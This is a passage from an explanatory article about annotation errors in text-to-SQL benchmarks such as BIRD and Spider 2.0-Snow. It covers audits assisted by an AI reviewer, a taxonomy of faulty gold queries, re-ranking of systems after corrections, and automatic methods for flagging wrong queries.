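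Narodytska and Vargaftik corrected the gold queries for the financial database and for BIRD's Formula One database, which has 174 questions, without changing the questions or evidence. One Formula One question asks where to find the introduction to the races at the Barcelona circuit, but the gold query returned the web address of the circuit's page. They report that all the systems they tested scored "a few percentage points" higher after the corrections.

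For the systems in the Lucy study, false negatives outnumbered reproduced errors, the opposite of what happened to MAC-SQL. The two results are compatible because the study included neither MAC-SQL nor DIN-SQL, and half of the corrected data came from one or more other databases. The study confirms that the join is wrong and that correcting the data changes scores, but it does not support the claim that corrections reverse a ranking.

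Narodytska and Vargaftik report a change of ranking with a different cause. They scored each answer to the corrected financial questions in two ways. The strict score is ordinary execution accuracy, and the relaxed score also accepts answers with extra columns.

| System | Strict score, out of 106 | Relaxed score, out of 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat2Query | 59 | 62 |
| Lucy | 56 | 68 |
| GPT-4 with column descriptions | 52 | 64 |
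| GPT-4 | 47 | 55 |

Chat2Query, a commercial system, ranks first on the strict score and third on the relaxed one. The comparison favors Lucy and GPT-4, which had 20 attempts at each question and passed if at least six were correct. Still, the GPT-4 system with column descriptions gains 12 questions under the relaxed rule, so even with corrected gold queries, scores depend heavily on guessing which columns the annotator wanted.

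The corrected set also seems to still contain at least one wrong gold query. Narodytska and Vargaftik list among Lucy's failures a question about a client whose card was opened on 21 October 1996. The gold query searches by the date the account was opened. Lucy searched by the date the card was opened, as the question asks, and was marked wrong.

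## The 2025 audit of BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow

In 2025, a team at the University of Illinois checked 498 examples from across BIRD's development set, whereas Wretblad and colleagues had read every question about one BIRD database. The team also made the first thorough check of Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI reviewer read each example first, and human experts then decided which of its objections were right. Jin, Zhu, Choi and Kang published the results in January 2026, reporting annotation errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD examples (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%).

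### Arcwise's list

The BIRD examples came from Mini-Dev, a set of 500 that BIRD's makers had picked from the development set. SQL experts at Arcwise had already reviewed Mini-Dev and, in 2024, published a spreadsheet of the problems they found. Two of the 500 examples were duplicates, and 161 of the remaining 498 (32.3%) had a fault in the question, the evidence or the gold query. Wretblad and colleagues found a similar rate, 34%, in their samples from four databases, but a much higher one, 49%, in the financial database.

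The Illinois team added 102 examples to this list, which is how 161 became 263. (The short conference version of the audit, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (2026), gives Arcwise's rate as 36.1% at one point, but its own count of 102 new examples fits only the lower figure.)

### An AI reviewer that runs its own queries

The team built SAR-Agent (SQL Annotation Reviewer) around OpenAI's o3 model. The model receives the question, the evidence, the gold query and the schema, and it can run queries on the database. It writes a query to test one aspect of the gold query, checks the result and writes the next, for up to 30 rounds. It averaged about five rounds per BIRD example and between seven and eight per Spider 2.0-Snow example. It then reports whether the gold query is correct and whether the question is ambiguous, gives its reasons, and proposes a new query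 if it found a mistake.

For BIRD, the team ran these tests on the databases from the full development set, because the copies supplied with Mini-Dev have fewer rows. With fewer rows, a wrong query is more likely to return the right result by coincidence.

Jin and Zhu print the whole sequence of test queries for example 416, which asks "What percentage of cards without power are in French?" In the card-game database, one table lists the cards and another has a row for each foreign-language version of each card. The gold query joins the two tables, counts the French rows and divides that count by the total number of joined rows.

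| Round | What SAR-Agent computed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cards without power | 31,053 |
| 2 | Rows after joining these cards to their foreign-language versions, keeping cards that have none | 128,569 |
| 3 | Cards without power that have a French version | 14,892 |
| 4 | The gold query's answer | 12.98% |
| 5 | 14,892 divided by 31,053 | 47.96% |
| 6 | The answer from a rewritten query | 47.96% |

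The second round shows that the join repeats each card once per language, so the gold query divides by the number of versions, although the question asks about cards. This is the same mistake as in the Leeds stadium example, where a query without DISTINCT counted concerts instead of stadiums.

This gold query is wrong, but the correct replacement is less certain. The obvious repair, adding DISTINCT to its count, would give about 86%, but the query's join would still drop cards that have no foreign-language version. The figures above imply that there are 13,797 of these cards. SAR-Agent's rewritten query keeps them in the total, which fits the wording of the question better. The team did not measure how often SAR-Agent's proposed queries were right, though people correcting an example could adopt one after checking it by hand.

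### The human stages

An example counted as faulty only if researchers confirmed the flag from SAR-Agent. Two of the four researchers independently judged each example that SAR-Agent had flagged as wrong or ambiguous. They ran parts of the gold query separately, tried modified versions of it and looked up outside facts. If they disagreed, all four discussed the example until they agreed. They counted a flag as correct if at least one of the stated reasons was valid.

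In the third stage, the researchers searched other examples on the same database for repeats of errors they had just confirmed, because annotators who misunderstand a column once are likely to misunderstand it again. Jin and Zhu describe this as a way to catch errors that SAR-Agent had missed.

The SQL experts in this audit were the researchers themselves, and they read SAR-Agent's argument before deciding whether a query was wrong. A fluent argument can be persuasive even when the query is defensible. Pourreza and Rafiei had at least hidden which query was gold. But the Illinois researchers rejected 46 of the 274 flags on BIRD and 9 of the 79 on Spider 2.0-Snow, so they did not approve flags automatically. They do not report how often the first two judges disagreed, which would have helped to show how many of these decisions were close.

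### What each stage found

| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Examples checked | 498 | 121 |
| Flagged by SAR-Agent | 274 | 79 |
| Flags that the researchers confirmed | 228 (83%) | 70 (89%) |
| Faulty examples added from Arcwise's list | 23 | no such list |
| Faulty examples added by the search for repeats | 12 | 6 |
| Total with annotation errors | 263 | 76 |

The percentages in the third row are SAR-Agent's precision, the share of its flags that were right. The numbers of added examples follow from the reported totals and the overlap with Arcwise. SAR-Agent found 138 of Arcwise's 161 examples (85.7%) by itself, and its other 90 confirmed flags were new. Arcwise had missed 102 examples in total, and people found the other 12 by looking for repeats.

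The 85.7% overlap is measured by example, and two reviewers can object to the same example for different reasons. Nine of the typical faults that Jin and Zhu list for BIRD occur in examples that Arcwise had marked for other reasons.

How many faults did everyone miss? Precision can't answer this, because it measures only false alarms. SAR-Agent left 224 BIRD examples unflagged, and according to the full paper the researchers searched these only for faults they already knew. (The conference version says that the team inspected each example, with language models as an aid. If so, fewer faults will have escaped.)

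The overlap with Arcwise allows a rough estimate of the total number of faulty examples. If SAR-Agent catches 85.7% of them, as it did with Arcwise's, its 228 confirmed flags imply about 266, almost exactly what the audit found. This estimate is probably too low, because faults that are easy for a human expert to notice are likely to be easy for a model too. *SALUS* independently tested SAR-Agent, without its human judges, on 298 hand-checked BIRD examples and reported an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of faults that a checker finds. If SAR-Agent's precision there was also about 83%, its recall was about 85%.

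In a later audit of BIRD's training set by the same researchers, o3 was again precise, at 90.6%, but caught only 24.5% of the errors that human experts flagged, according to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (2026). Recall can't have been that low on Mini-Dev, because even if all 498 examples were faulty, the 228 that o3 caught would be 46% of them. But the training-set result shows that an AI reviewer can miss most of the errors that experts find when they check every example. The error rates of 52.8% and 62.8% are therefore more likely to be too low than too high by the team's own definition of an error.

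SAR-Agent cost $0.44 per example on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow, or about $350 for the whole audit. In the slides for the conference talk, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken* (2026), Kang compares this with about $100 for a human annotation. The comparison slightly understates the program's cost, because its reports are only useful once an expert has checked them, and the $350 doesn't include the expert's time.

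### Four types of fault

Jin and Zhu sort the faults into four types, E1 to E4. The types differ mainly in what a reviewer has to look at to notice the fault.

| Type | Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev, of 263 | Spider 2.0-Snow, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | The query doesn't match the question, which is visible without opening the database | 77 (29%) | 37 (49%) |
| E2 | The query doesn't fit the tables or the data in them | 152 (58%) | 44 (58%) |
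| E3 | The query or the evidence relies on a false belief about the subject | 28 (11%) | 9 (12%) |
| E4 | The question has several reasonable readings, or doesn't make clear what to return | 78 (30%) | 18 (24%) |

An example can have faults of more than one type, so the columns add up to more than the totals. E2 is the most common type in both benchmarks. It includes joins on a column that isn't unique, such as the district join in the financial database.

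The high error rates don't come only from objections to vague questions. At least 185 of 498 examples in BIRD (37%) and 58 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (48%) are faulty without having an E4 fault.

### Examples from BIRD

Questions 92 and 149 ask for values strictly between two limits, but their gold queries use BETWEEN, which in SQL includes the limits (E1). Suppose a question asks for salaries above 6,000 and below 10,000:

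```sql
WHERE salary BETWEEN 6000 AND 10000

WHERE salary > 6000 AND salary < 10000
```

The first condition also admits someone who earns exactly 6,000 or exactly 10,000. If nobody in the database does, the two queries return the same result, and the fault doesn't affect any system's score. Other E1 faults are more serious. One question asks by what percentage one speed is higher than another, and the gold query divides the difference by the faster speed instead of the slower one. With speeds of 200 and 160, it would return 20% instead of 25%.

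The clearest E2 case is a column called rtype in BIRD's database of California schools. Some rows in this database describe schools and others describe whole school districts, and rtype distinguishes them. Here is an invented table of the same kind:

| name | rtype | students tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hill High | S | 310 |
| Lake High | S | 450 |
| Lake District | D | 1,900 |

A query for the school with the most students tested should keep only the rows where rtype is "S", which gives Lake High. Without that condition, the query returns Lake District, which is not a school. The gold queries for five BIRD questions about schools omit the condition because BIRD describes the rtype column as "unuseful".

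BIRD's double-blind procedure could not catch this shared misunderstanding because both annotators read the same description. Text-to-SQL systems also receive the description, so a system can score a point by relying on it and repeating the error. If a system instead checks the data and accounts for the districts, its correct answer can be marked wrong.

Other E2 faults come from misunderstanding what a table's rows represent. In an online forum's database, one table records who owns each post and another records who edited it. Six questions ask about a particular user's posts, but the gold queries search the table of edits, so they include posts that the user only edited. In a student club's database, an event can have several budget rows. An event with $300 for food and $200 for advertising has a budget of $500, but three gold queries treat each row as a whole budget.

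A reviewer needs some knowledge of the subject to spot an E3 error. In Formula One results, a status such as "+2 Laps" means that the driver ended the race two laps behind the winner. The gold queries for five questions don't count such drivers as finishers. Under the rule that Jin and Zhu cite in the journal version, a driver who completes at least 90% of the winner's distance counts as a finisher. In a 50-lap race, a driver two laps down has completed 96% and counts as a finisher, while one seven laps down has completed 86% and does not.

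The preprint of the same paper gives a simpler explanation, that any driver with such a status finished the race. The gold queries are wrong under both explanations, but the two differ on whether a driver who is seven laps down finished, so they lead to different corrections. Corrections based on domain knowledge often have this problem, because an auditor has to choose an authority and the person who asked the question may have had another one in mind. Misunderstandings about lapped drivers, the meaning of "K-12" and the calculation of patients' ages account for 17 of BIRD's 28 E3 examples.

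Question 1175, from a medical database, has a typical E4 fault. It asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", but the patient and examination tables both have a Diagnosis column, and neither the question nor the evidence specifies which one to use. The gold query is disputed, like the one about car makers' names.

The 52.8% figure covers faults in any part of an example, not just wrong gold queries. The team later released a version of Mini-Dev that corrects the gold queries but leaves the questions and evidence unchanged. According to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, this version changes 16.1% of the gold queries, or about 80, far fewer than the 152 examples with an E2 fault. Presumably many of the other gold queries follow the question and evidence as written, and the fault lies in the question or evidence the annotators wrote.

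### Examples from Spider 2.0-Snow

One question in Spider 2.0-Snow asks for a daily weather summary for July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5. The gold query contains this expression:

```sql
ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)
```

Snowflake's ST_POINT function expects the longitude first, but the gold query puts the latitude first. The question is about a spot in the Persian Gulf, north of Qatar, and the gold query looks up the weather in northern Ukraine. Snowflake reports no error because both numbers are valid in either position, and a reader can't tell from a table of temperatures which place it describes. A system that correctly puts the longitude first will fail this question.

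Four other gold queries leave out the last day of the period they are supposed to cover. They convert the start and end dates to timestamps and keep the records in between, but Snowflake converts a date to midnight at the start of that day. A query for 1 to 31 July therefore stops at 00:00 on 31 July and excludes a record from 09:30 that morning. If the data is evenly spread, a count for the month is about 3% too low, which is enough to mark a correct system's answer wrong.

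Jin and Zhu classify both of these as E1. Some gold queries also omit a condition that the question states, such as a restriction to "utility patents". The E3 faults include two queries about forward citations, the citations that a patent receives from later patents. Both queries join the tables on the wrong column, so they count the patents that each patent cites. The annotators used the right column for a third question about forward citations, which suggests that the other two are slips rather than a different reading of the term.

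In seven of the 18 E4 examples, the gold query removes quotation marks from the results, but the question doesn't ask for this. A system that returns the right values with their quotation marks fails. The fault is an unstated format requirement, which a system can meet only by luck or by having seen how the benchmark's gold queries are written. Calling these questions ambiguous is a stretch, since hardly anyone would read them as a request to remove punctuation.

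SAR-Agent also had less information about Spider 2.0-Snow, whose databases are so large that the team showed it only the schemas of tables that the gold query uses. This made it hard for SAR-Agent to notice when an annotator had chosen the wrong table, because the right one might not have been among those schemas. The researchers could have spotted such cases themselves, but only if something else had drawn their attention to the example.

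### Why the Spider 2.0-Snow rate fell from 66.1% to 62.8%

The conference version of the audit found errors in 80 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples, or 66.1%, while the full paper reports 76. The counts differ because the two papers used different versions of the questions, not because the researchers changed their standards. Spider 2.0's maintainers reworded many of the questions on 13 July 2025 to make them less ambiguous, and only the full paper used the new wording.

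The maintainers had reworded 71 of the 121 questions, but this fixed only four faulty examples.

| Type | Before the rewording | After the rewording |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 39 | 37 |
| E2 | 44 | 44 |
| E3 | 9 | 9 |
| E4 | 20 | 18 |
| Examples with any fault | 80 | 76 |

Rewording a question can clarify its meaning, and it can remove an E1 fault by dropping a condition that the gold query ignores. It cannot fix a query that counts rows twice after a join, and the number of E2 faults stayed the same.

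The rewording also introduced new errors in six examples. One question is what percentage of motorcyclist deaths involved riders with and without helmets. The new version adds a formula that divides the number of deaths by the number of collisions, which would give 120% if twelve riders died in ten collisions. These six examples already had other errors, so the new ones did not raise the overall error rate.

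### How far the two rates extend

Only 121 of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 questions had public gold queries, and outsiders can't check the rest. If the 121 were a random sample, the true rate for the whole benchmark would probably be within about eight points of 62.8%. But the maintainers chose which gold queries to publish, so the hidden ones could be better or worse.

Mini-Dev isn't a random sample of BIRD either, but there is better evidence that its error rate is typical. For a separate experiment, the team drew 100 examples at random from the whole development set and found that 48 needed correcting. The corrections moved some systems up or down by as many as nine places in the ranking.

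The team audited the Spider 2.0-Snow gold queries as they stood on 20 August 2025, and the maintainers updated them on 29 October, before the paper came out. The 62.8% error rate therefore applies to scores that developers calculated with the older files, and the updated queries may have a different error rate.

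## Re-scoring the BIRD leaderboard on corrected examples

A faulty example can lower a system's score, raise it or leave it unchanged, so the 52.8% error rate doesn't show how far off the scores are. To measure the effect, Jin, Zhu and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had faults and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. Scores rose by eight points on average after the corrections, but individual changes ranged from a loss of four points to a gain of 19. CHESS rose from seventh place to joint first, and the previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. The experiment is good evidence that the faults affect some systems much more than others, but weaker evidence for the new ranking, because many systems are only a question or two apart.

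### What the researchers changed

SAR-Agent, the AI reviewer from the audit, generated a report on each example. The researchers revised what they agreed was wrong and ran SAR-Agent on the example again. They continued until its report matched their judgment, for up to three rounds.

| Part of the example | Number of examples in which it changed |
|---|---|
| Gold query | 41 |
| Question | 19 |
| Evidence | 17 |
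| Data in the database | 6 |
| Schema description | 1 |

Many examples needed more than one change, so the numbers add up to more than 48. In seven of the 48, only parts other than the gold query changed. The schema correction concerns the California schools database, where BIRD had described the rtype column as "unuseful".

The 16 systems are all those on the BIRD leaderboard in August 2025 whose public code the team could run. The team ran six with at least one substitute model because of cost or lack of access. CHESS, for example, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o because the team had no access to Google Cloud. The results therefore apply to the versions the team ran, not the exact ones the developers submitted.

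### Example 985: the slowest third lap

Example 985 asks which driver in the French Grand Prix has the slowest time in the third lap. With the table names written out in full, the original gold query amounts to this:

```sql
SELECT lapTimes.driverId
FROM lapTimes JOIN races ON races.raceId = lapTimes.raceId
WHERE lapTimes.lap = 3 AND races.name = 'French Grand Prix'
ORDER BY lapTimes.time DESC LIMIT 1
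```

The question doesn't make clear whether to search one French Grand Prix or all of them. It also asks "who", which could mean the driver's name or the driver's number in the database.

The query has a fault of its own. The time column contains text, so the database sorts it character by character, and a colon comes after every digit in the sorting order. Here are three lap times (the first two are invented) in both orders:

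| Sorted as text, highest first | Sorted as times, slowest first |
|---|---|
| 2:05.100 | 11:00.365 |
| 1:45.000 | 2:05.100 |
| 11:00.365 | 1:45.000 |

The faulty query sorts an eleven-minute lap below one of less than two minutes. The original data contained no lap that would expose this mistake, so the query still put the right driver first.

The corrected question covers every French Grand Prix and asks for the driver's id. The corrected query converts each time to milliseconds before sorting. The researchers also added an invented driver to the database, number 1111, with a third lap of 11:00.365, so a query that sorts the times as text now returns the wrong driver and no longer earns the point by coincidence. According to the conference version by Jin and colleagues, OpenSearch-SQL earned the point on the original example and lost it on the corrected one, which is consistent with sorting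 the times as text.

### Scores before and after

Each system answered 100 questions, so the scores below are both percentages and numbers of questions.

| System | Original | Corrected | Change | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 | 71 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 | 69 | −2 | 2 | 11 |
| CSC-SQL | 67 | 74 | +7 | 3 | 6 |
| GSR | 66 | 68 | +2 | 4 | 13 |
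| Alpha-SQL | 65 | 78 | +13 | 5 | 3 |
| GenaSQL | 64 | 81 | +17 | 6 | 1 |
| CHESS | 62 | 81 | +19 | 7 | 1 |
| E-SQL | 62 | 70 | +8 | 7 | 8 |
| OmniSQL | 60 | 69 | +9 | 9 | 11 |
| RSL-SQL | 60 | 76 | +16 | 9 | 4 |
| DTS-SQL | 60 | 56 | −4 | 9 | 15 |
| TA-SQL | 59 | 70 | +11 | 12 | 8 |
| DIN-SQL | 59 | 70 | +11 | 12 | 8 |
| MAC-SQL | 58 | 75 | +17 | 14 | 5 |
| DAIL-SQL | 56 | 68 | +12 | 15 | 13 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 | 52 | −4 | 15 | 16 |

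Jin, Zhu and colleagues summarise the relative changes as −7% to +31%. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56 to 52 points (−7%), and CHESS rose from 62 to 81 (+31%).

For the average system, correcting the 48 examples changed 16.4 verdicts from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. About half of the verdicts on these examples therefore changed, and the net effect of the original errors was to lower the systems' scores.

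MAC-SQL gained 17 points on the corrected examples, and only three of its answers went from being marked right to being marked wrong, the fewest of any system. But Wretblad and colleagues had found that MAC-SQL's score fell when they corrected the gold queries for BIRD's financial database. They ran it on GPT-3.5, whereas Jin, Zhu and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o with different questions. How much a system benefits from wrong gold queries evidently depends on the model, the questions and the method.

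### One system loses points for DISTINCT, another gains them for omitting it

Question 1286 asks how many patients with an abnormal level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that doctors measure in blood tests, are admitted to the hospital. With full table names, the original gold query amounts to this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(Patient.ID)
FROM Patient JOIN Laboratory ON Laboratory.ID = Patient.ID
WHERE Patient.Admission = '+' AND Laboratory.ALP >= 300
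```

The laboratory table can hold many test results for one patient, so without DISTINCT the query counts abnormal results instead of patients.

Annotators also left out DISTINCT in questions 416, 605 and 1302. CHESS answered these three and the earlier question correctly, while OpenSearch-SQL left out DISTINCT in all four.

| Points on the four questions | Original gold queries | Corrected gold queries |
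|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 0 | 4 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 4 | 0 |

On the whole sample, OpenSearch-SQL was nine points ahead of CHESS before the corrections and twelve points behind afterwards. These four questions account for eight points of that 21-point change.

The evidence notes may explain why a system would leave out DISTINCT. Many notes for the same medical database include an instruction to count distinct patients, and the gold queries for those questions do so. The note for question 1286 has no such instruction, so a system that follows the notes literally might keep duplicates, although the question plainly asks about patients. Models can also learn the omission from faulty training data, as Kang and colleagues found in a small training experiment.

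CHESS gained 12 points on examples where the researchers had corrected only the gold query. For 11 of them, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected gold query, so these were false negatives. It gained another 14 on examples where the researchers had also changed the question or evidence. Those gains are harder to interpret, because CHESS may have answered correctly only after the question was clarified.

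### Why some systems gained more

The paper's descriptions of the systems suggest two explanations for the uneven gains. The first is fine-tuning, since the four systems built on models fine-tuned for text-to-SQL (CSC-SQL, OmniSQL, DTS-SQL and SFT CodeS-15B) gained two points on average, while the other twelve gained ten. A model trained on human-written gold queries may have learned annotators' habits, which stop earning points when the gold queries change. The second explanation applies to Contextual-SQL, whose generator isn't fine-tuned but which uses a separate reward model to choose among candidate queries. The reward model's name suggests that it was made for BIRD, so it may give higher scores to the kind of query that BIRD's annotators would write.

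The other explanation is that the correction procedure may have favoured systems that use OpenAI models, if models from one company tend to interpret unclear questions the same way. The researchers revised each example until it passed SAR-Agent's check, and SAR-Agent runs on o3, an OpenAI model. The ten systems that generate their queries with OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 11 points on average, and the other six gained three.

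The two explanations are hard to separate because none of the GPT-4o systems is fine-tuned. Alpha-SQL is the most informative case because it generates queries with an open model from another company, also without fine-tuning. Its 13-point gain fits the first explanation better, but this is evidence from only one system.

### Points from faulty examples

Only 52 of the 100 examples needed no correction, so at least 10 of CHESS's original 62 points came from the 48 faulty examples. At most 22 did, because CHESS's answers to 26 of the faulty examples were marked wrong before the corrections and right after them.

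CHESS went from right to wrong on only four of the faulty examples, so it got the point on at least six both before and after the corrections. A correct system can therefore still score on a faulty example. Sometimes the fault is in the question or the evidence, and the system guesses the intended reading. In other cases the gold query is wrong but returns the right result on the available data, as in example 985.

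The lists show 26 gains and 4 losses for CHESS, which should have raised its score by 22 points, from 62 to 84, but its corrected score is 81. The lists include only examples that the researchers corrected, so CHESS must have had a net loss of three points on the other 52 examples. Most likely, CHESS ran again on the corrected version and wrote different queries for some questions that had not changed.

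OpenSearch-SQL has a smaller mismatch in the other direction. It had 10 gains and 14 losses on the corrected examples but lost only two points overall, so it must have gained two on the unchanged ones. For SFT CodeS-15B, 9 gains and 13 losses match its four-point fall. The mismatches nearly cancel out across all 16 systems. The listed changes imply an average rise of 8.4 points, and the actual average rise is 8.1. For any one system, however, a change of two or three points may be unrelated to the corrections.

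### How certain is the new ranking?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues measure the change in ranking with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n systems, and d as the difference between a system's two ranks, the formula is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Tied systems each get the average of their places, which makes the formula approximate, but the difference here is negligible. For the 16 systems in the table, the squared differences in rank add up to 461, so the correlation between the original and corrected rankings is 1 − 2,766/4,080, or 0.32.

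The ranking on the original 100 examples has a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on BIRD's full development set, so the sample reproduces the official order fairly well despite its small size and the substitute models. The researchers conclude from the drop to 0.32 that annotation errors make the leaderboard unreliable.

The lower correlation, 0.32, has a reported p-value of 0.23, meaning that two unrelated rankings of 16 systems would show a correlation at least this far from zero 23% of the time. This tests whether the rankings are related, not whether the corrections changed the order, and a high p-value does not show that the rankings are unrelated. With so few systems, the measured correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

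The scores are also imprecise. A score of 70 on 100 random questions has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and ten of the 16 systems originally scored between 56 and 62. Two more correct answers would have moved MAC-SQL from 14th place to joint ninth on the original examples, and GSR from 13th to joint eighth on the corrected ones. The researchers report an average shift of roughly five places, so a difference of two questions can be enough to produce a typical shift.

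Testing every system on the same 100 questions twice solves part of this problem, because an unusually easy or hard sample can't explain why CHESS's score rose. Its verdict changed on 30 of the corrected examples, 26 times in its favour. Tossing a coin 30 times would give such a lopsided result less than once in 10,000 attempts, so CHESS would almost certainly gain from corrections to the rest of the development set too. The same test gives no clear answer for SFT CodeS-15B, which had 9 gains and 13 losses, because a split at least that uneven would come up by chance about half the time. The other three falls in score are no larger, so it isn't clear that correcting the whole set would lower any system's score.

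The repeated test also provides evidence that the corrections help some systems more than others, which is necessary for a real change in ranking. The 16 changes have a standard deviation of about eight points, whereas chance would produce about five if each correction were equally likely to help any system.

100 questions are too few to rank 16 systems reliably, even when both rankings use the same questions. Of the 120 pairs of systems, 42 swapped places after the corrections. In 32 of those, the lead was five points or less on at least one version of the data, which could easily be luck. Only one of the 42 pairs was at least ten points apart on both versions, which is roughly the lead needed to rule out luck. In that pair, Contextual-SQL was 11 points ahead of CHESS on the original examples and 10 points behind on the corrected ones.

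The experiment supports Jin, Zhu and colleagues' advice that developers check the data and look at failed questions before relying on a leaderboard. It would be a mistake to replace the old ranking with the new one and choose, say, the fifth-place system over the eighth.

### What happens with other corrections

The new ranking also depends on which parts of an example the researchers correct. They scored the 16 systems on three more versions of the sample. One has all the corrections except the database changes. The other two keep the original questions and evidence and replace only the faulty gold queries, one with SAR-Agent's proposals and the other with queries repaired by people.

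| Version | Average score | Rank correlation with the fully corrected version | Place of Contextual-SQL | Place of GSR | Place of CHESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4 | 0.32 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Fully corrected | 70.5 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 1 |
| No changes to the databases | 71.8 | 0.95 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| Only gold queries, by SAR-Agent | 64.6 | 0.73 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Only gold queries, by people | 70.4 | 0.59 | 13 | 3 | 1 |

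The changes to the databases hardly affect the systems' ranking. They lower the average score by about one point, presumably because some wrong queries no longer match the reference results by coincidence.

The two versions with new gold queries differ because people and SAR-Agent made different assumptions when repairing them. Suppose the evidence wrongly equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. The human repair follows the evidence as written and includes kindergarten. SAR-Agent's query is written for corrected evidence, so it leaves kindergarten out. A system that follows the uncorrected evidence then fails, which helps to explain why the average is only 64.6. Jin, Zhu and colleagues also use this difference to explain why SAR-Agent's version is closer to the fully corrected ranking (0.73) than the human one is (0.59).

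When people repair only the gold queries, the average score is almost the same as with all the corrections. Clearer questions are therefore not necessary for the average rise of eight points, but they do affect which systems benefit. GSR falls from fourth place to 13th in the fully corrected version, one of the largest falls in the experiment, but rises to joint third with human repairs to the gold queries alone. CHESS comes first or joint first in all four corrected versions.

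## Finding wrong gold queries by automatic checks

Jin and Zhu's team corrected 48 examples, but BIRD's public sets contain almost 11,000, too many to correct by hand. Several teams have built programs that flag the gold queries most likely to be wrong, so that people only need to read those. The programs differ mainly in whether they compare a gold query with the question, a small invented database, queries from other systems, or the declared structure of the database.

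### Asking a model directly

The simplest check is to show a language model the question and the query and ask whether they match. This is harder than it sounds, because a wrong query usually runs and returns plausible values. *NL2SQL-BUGs* gives the example "What are the ids of high school students who do not have friends?" The correct query takes all the students and removes those who appear in the table of friends:

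```sql
SELECT id FROM highschooler
EXCEPT
SELECT student_id FROM friend
```

With INTERSECT instead of EXCEPT, the query returns the ids of students who do have friends, which are still valid student ids.

*NL2SQL-BUGs* contains 2,018 pairs of questions and queries, in which experts marked the errors and sorted them into 31 types. Models judged the pairs correctly 75.16% of the time on average. In the same study, models searched BIRD's development set and found 106 errors (6.91% of examples). People found errors at a much higher rate when they checked part of that set for *SALUS*. Two PhD students read 200 random examples, with two professors settling their disagreements, and found 68 errors (34%).

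A newer model, GPT-5.4, also found relatively few wrong gold answers. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), it graded a system's answers with the gold query in view and judged 161 of the gold answers (10.5%) wrong. The study warns that its results depend on the grader's rulings.

Letting a model run queries on the database helps it find wrong gold queries. SAR-Agent, which does this, had 83% precision on BIRD Mini-Dev, but its underlying model later missed most of the errors in BIRD's training set.

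### Translating the query back into words

In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) tested two checks that divide the judgment into smaller steps. The team works at Google and used Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout.

In a check called round-trip critique, the model receives the query and the schema but not the question, and writes the question that the query would answer. In a separate call, the model compares this question with the original and rates their similarity from 1 to 5. The program rejects the query if the rating is below 4.

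For the question "How many stadiums in Leeds held a concert in 2024?", the faulty query omits DISTINCT. An accurate translation of that query is "How many concerts took place at stadiums in Leeds in 2024?" The two questions differ in meaning, so the rating should be low.

The model must translate the query without seeing the original question, because otherwise it might read the intended meaning into the query. The check can still fail if the translation is loose. For example, "How many Leeds stadiums had concerts in 2024?" is a plausible translation of the faulty query that hides the missing DISTINCT.

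### Running the query on invented data

The Google team's other check, synthetic execution, works like a software test. The model reads the question, invents a tiny database and works out the right answer for it. The program then runs the query on that database and rejects the query if the result is different.

One question in the audit was "How many cities are there in Orange County, Virginia?" The gold query uses COUNT(city), without DISTINCT. Suppose the model invents these rows:

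| city | county |
|---|---|
| Ashby | Orange |
| Ashby | Orange |
| Milton | Orange |

There are 2 cities, but the gold query returns 3. In the benchmark's data, each city in Orange County appears only once, so the gold query returns the right number and the error doesn't show. For Loudoun County, the same query would return 36 instead of 16.

Alrashed and colleagues argue that a model can invent a few rows with an obvious answer much more easily than it can write a flawless query. The model can also deliberately include duplicates, zeros and missing values, which a random sample of real rows might lack. But the invented data can break the conventions of the real database. In one case the model recorded superheroes' missing heights as −1, and a correct query for the average height then failed the test.

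The team measured the checks on gold queries and on queries from a strong text-to-SQL system:

| Check | Share of wrong queries rejected | Share of correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Translating back into words | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Running on invented data | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Rejecting if any of the three rejects | 63.6% | 32.6% |

A query counts as "correct" here if it is the gold query or returns the same result. Some of the "correct" queries that the checks rejected were gold queries with real faults, which led the team to audit the benchmarks.

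### The Google audit of three benchmarks

The audit covered BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark built on eight databases from the data science site Kaggle. The check with invented data rejected 1,067 gold queries. The team split these into two groups by whether the check accepted or rejected the text-to-SQL system's query for the same question. They drew 15 gold queries at random from each group in each benchmark and judged all 90 themselves.

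| Flawed gold queries | Check rejected only the gold query | Check rejected both queries |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Spider | 15 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| KaggleDBQA | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| All three | 43 of 45 | 20 of 45 |
| Size of the group sampled from | 358 | 709 |

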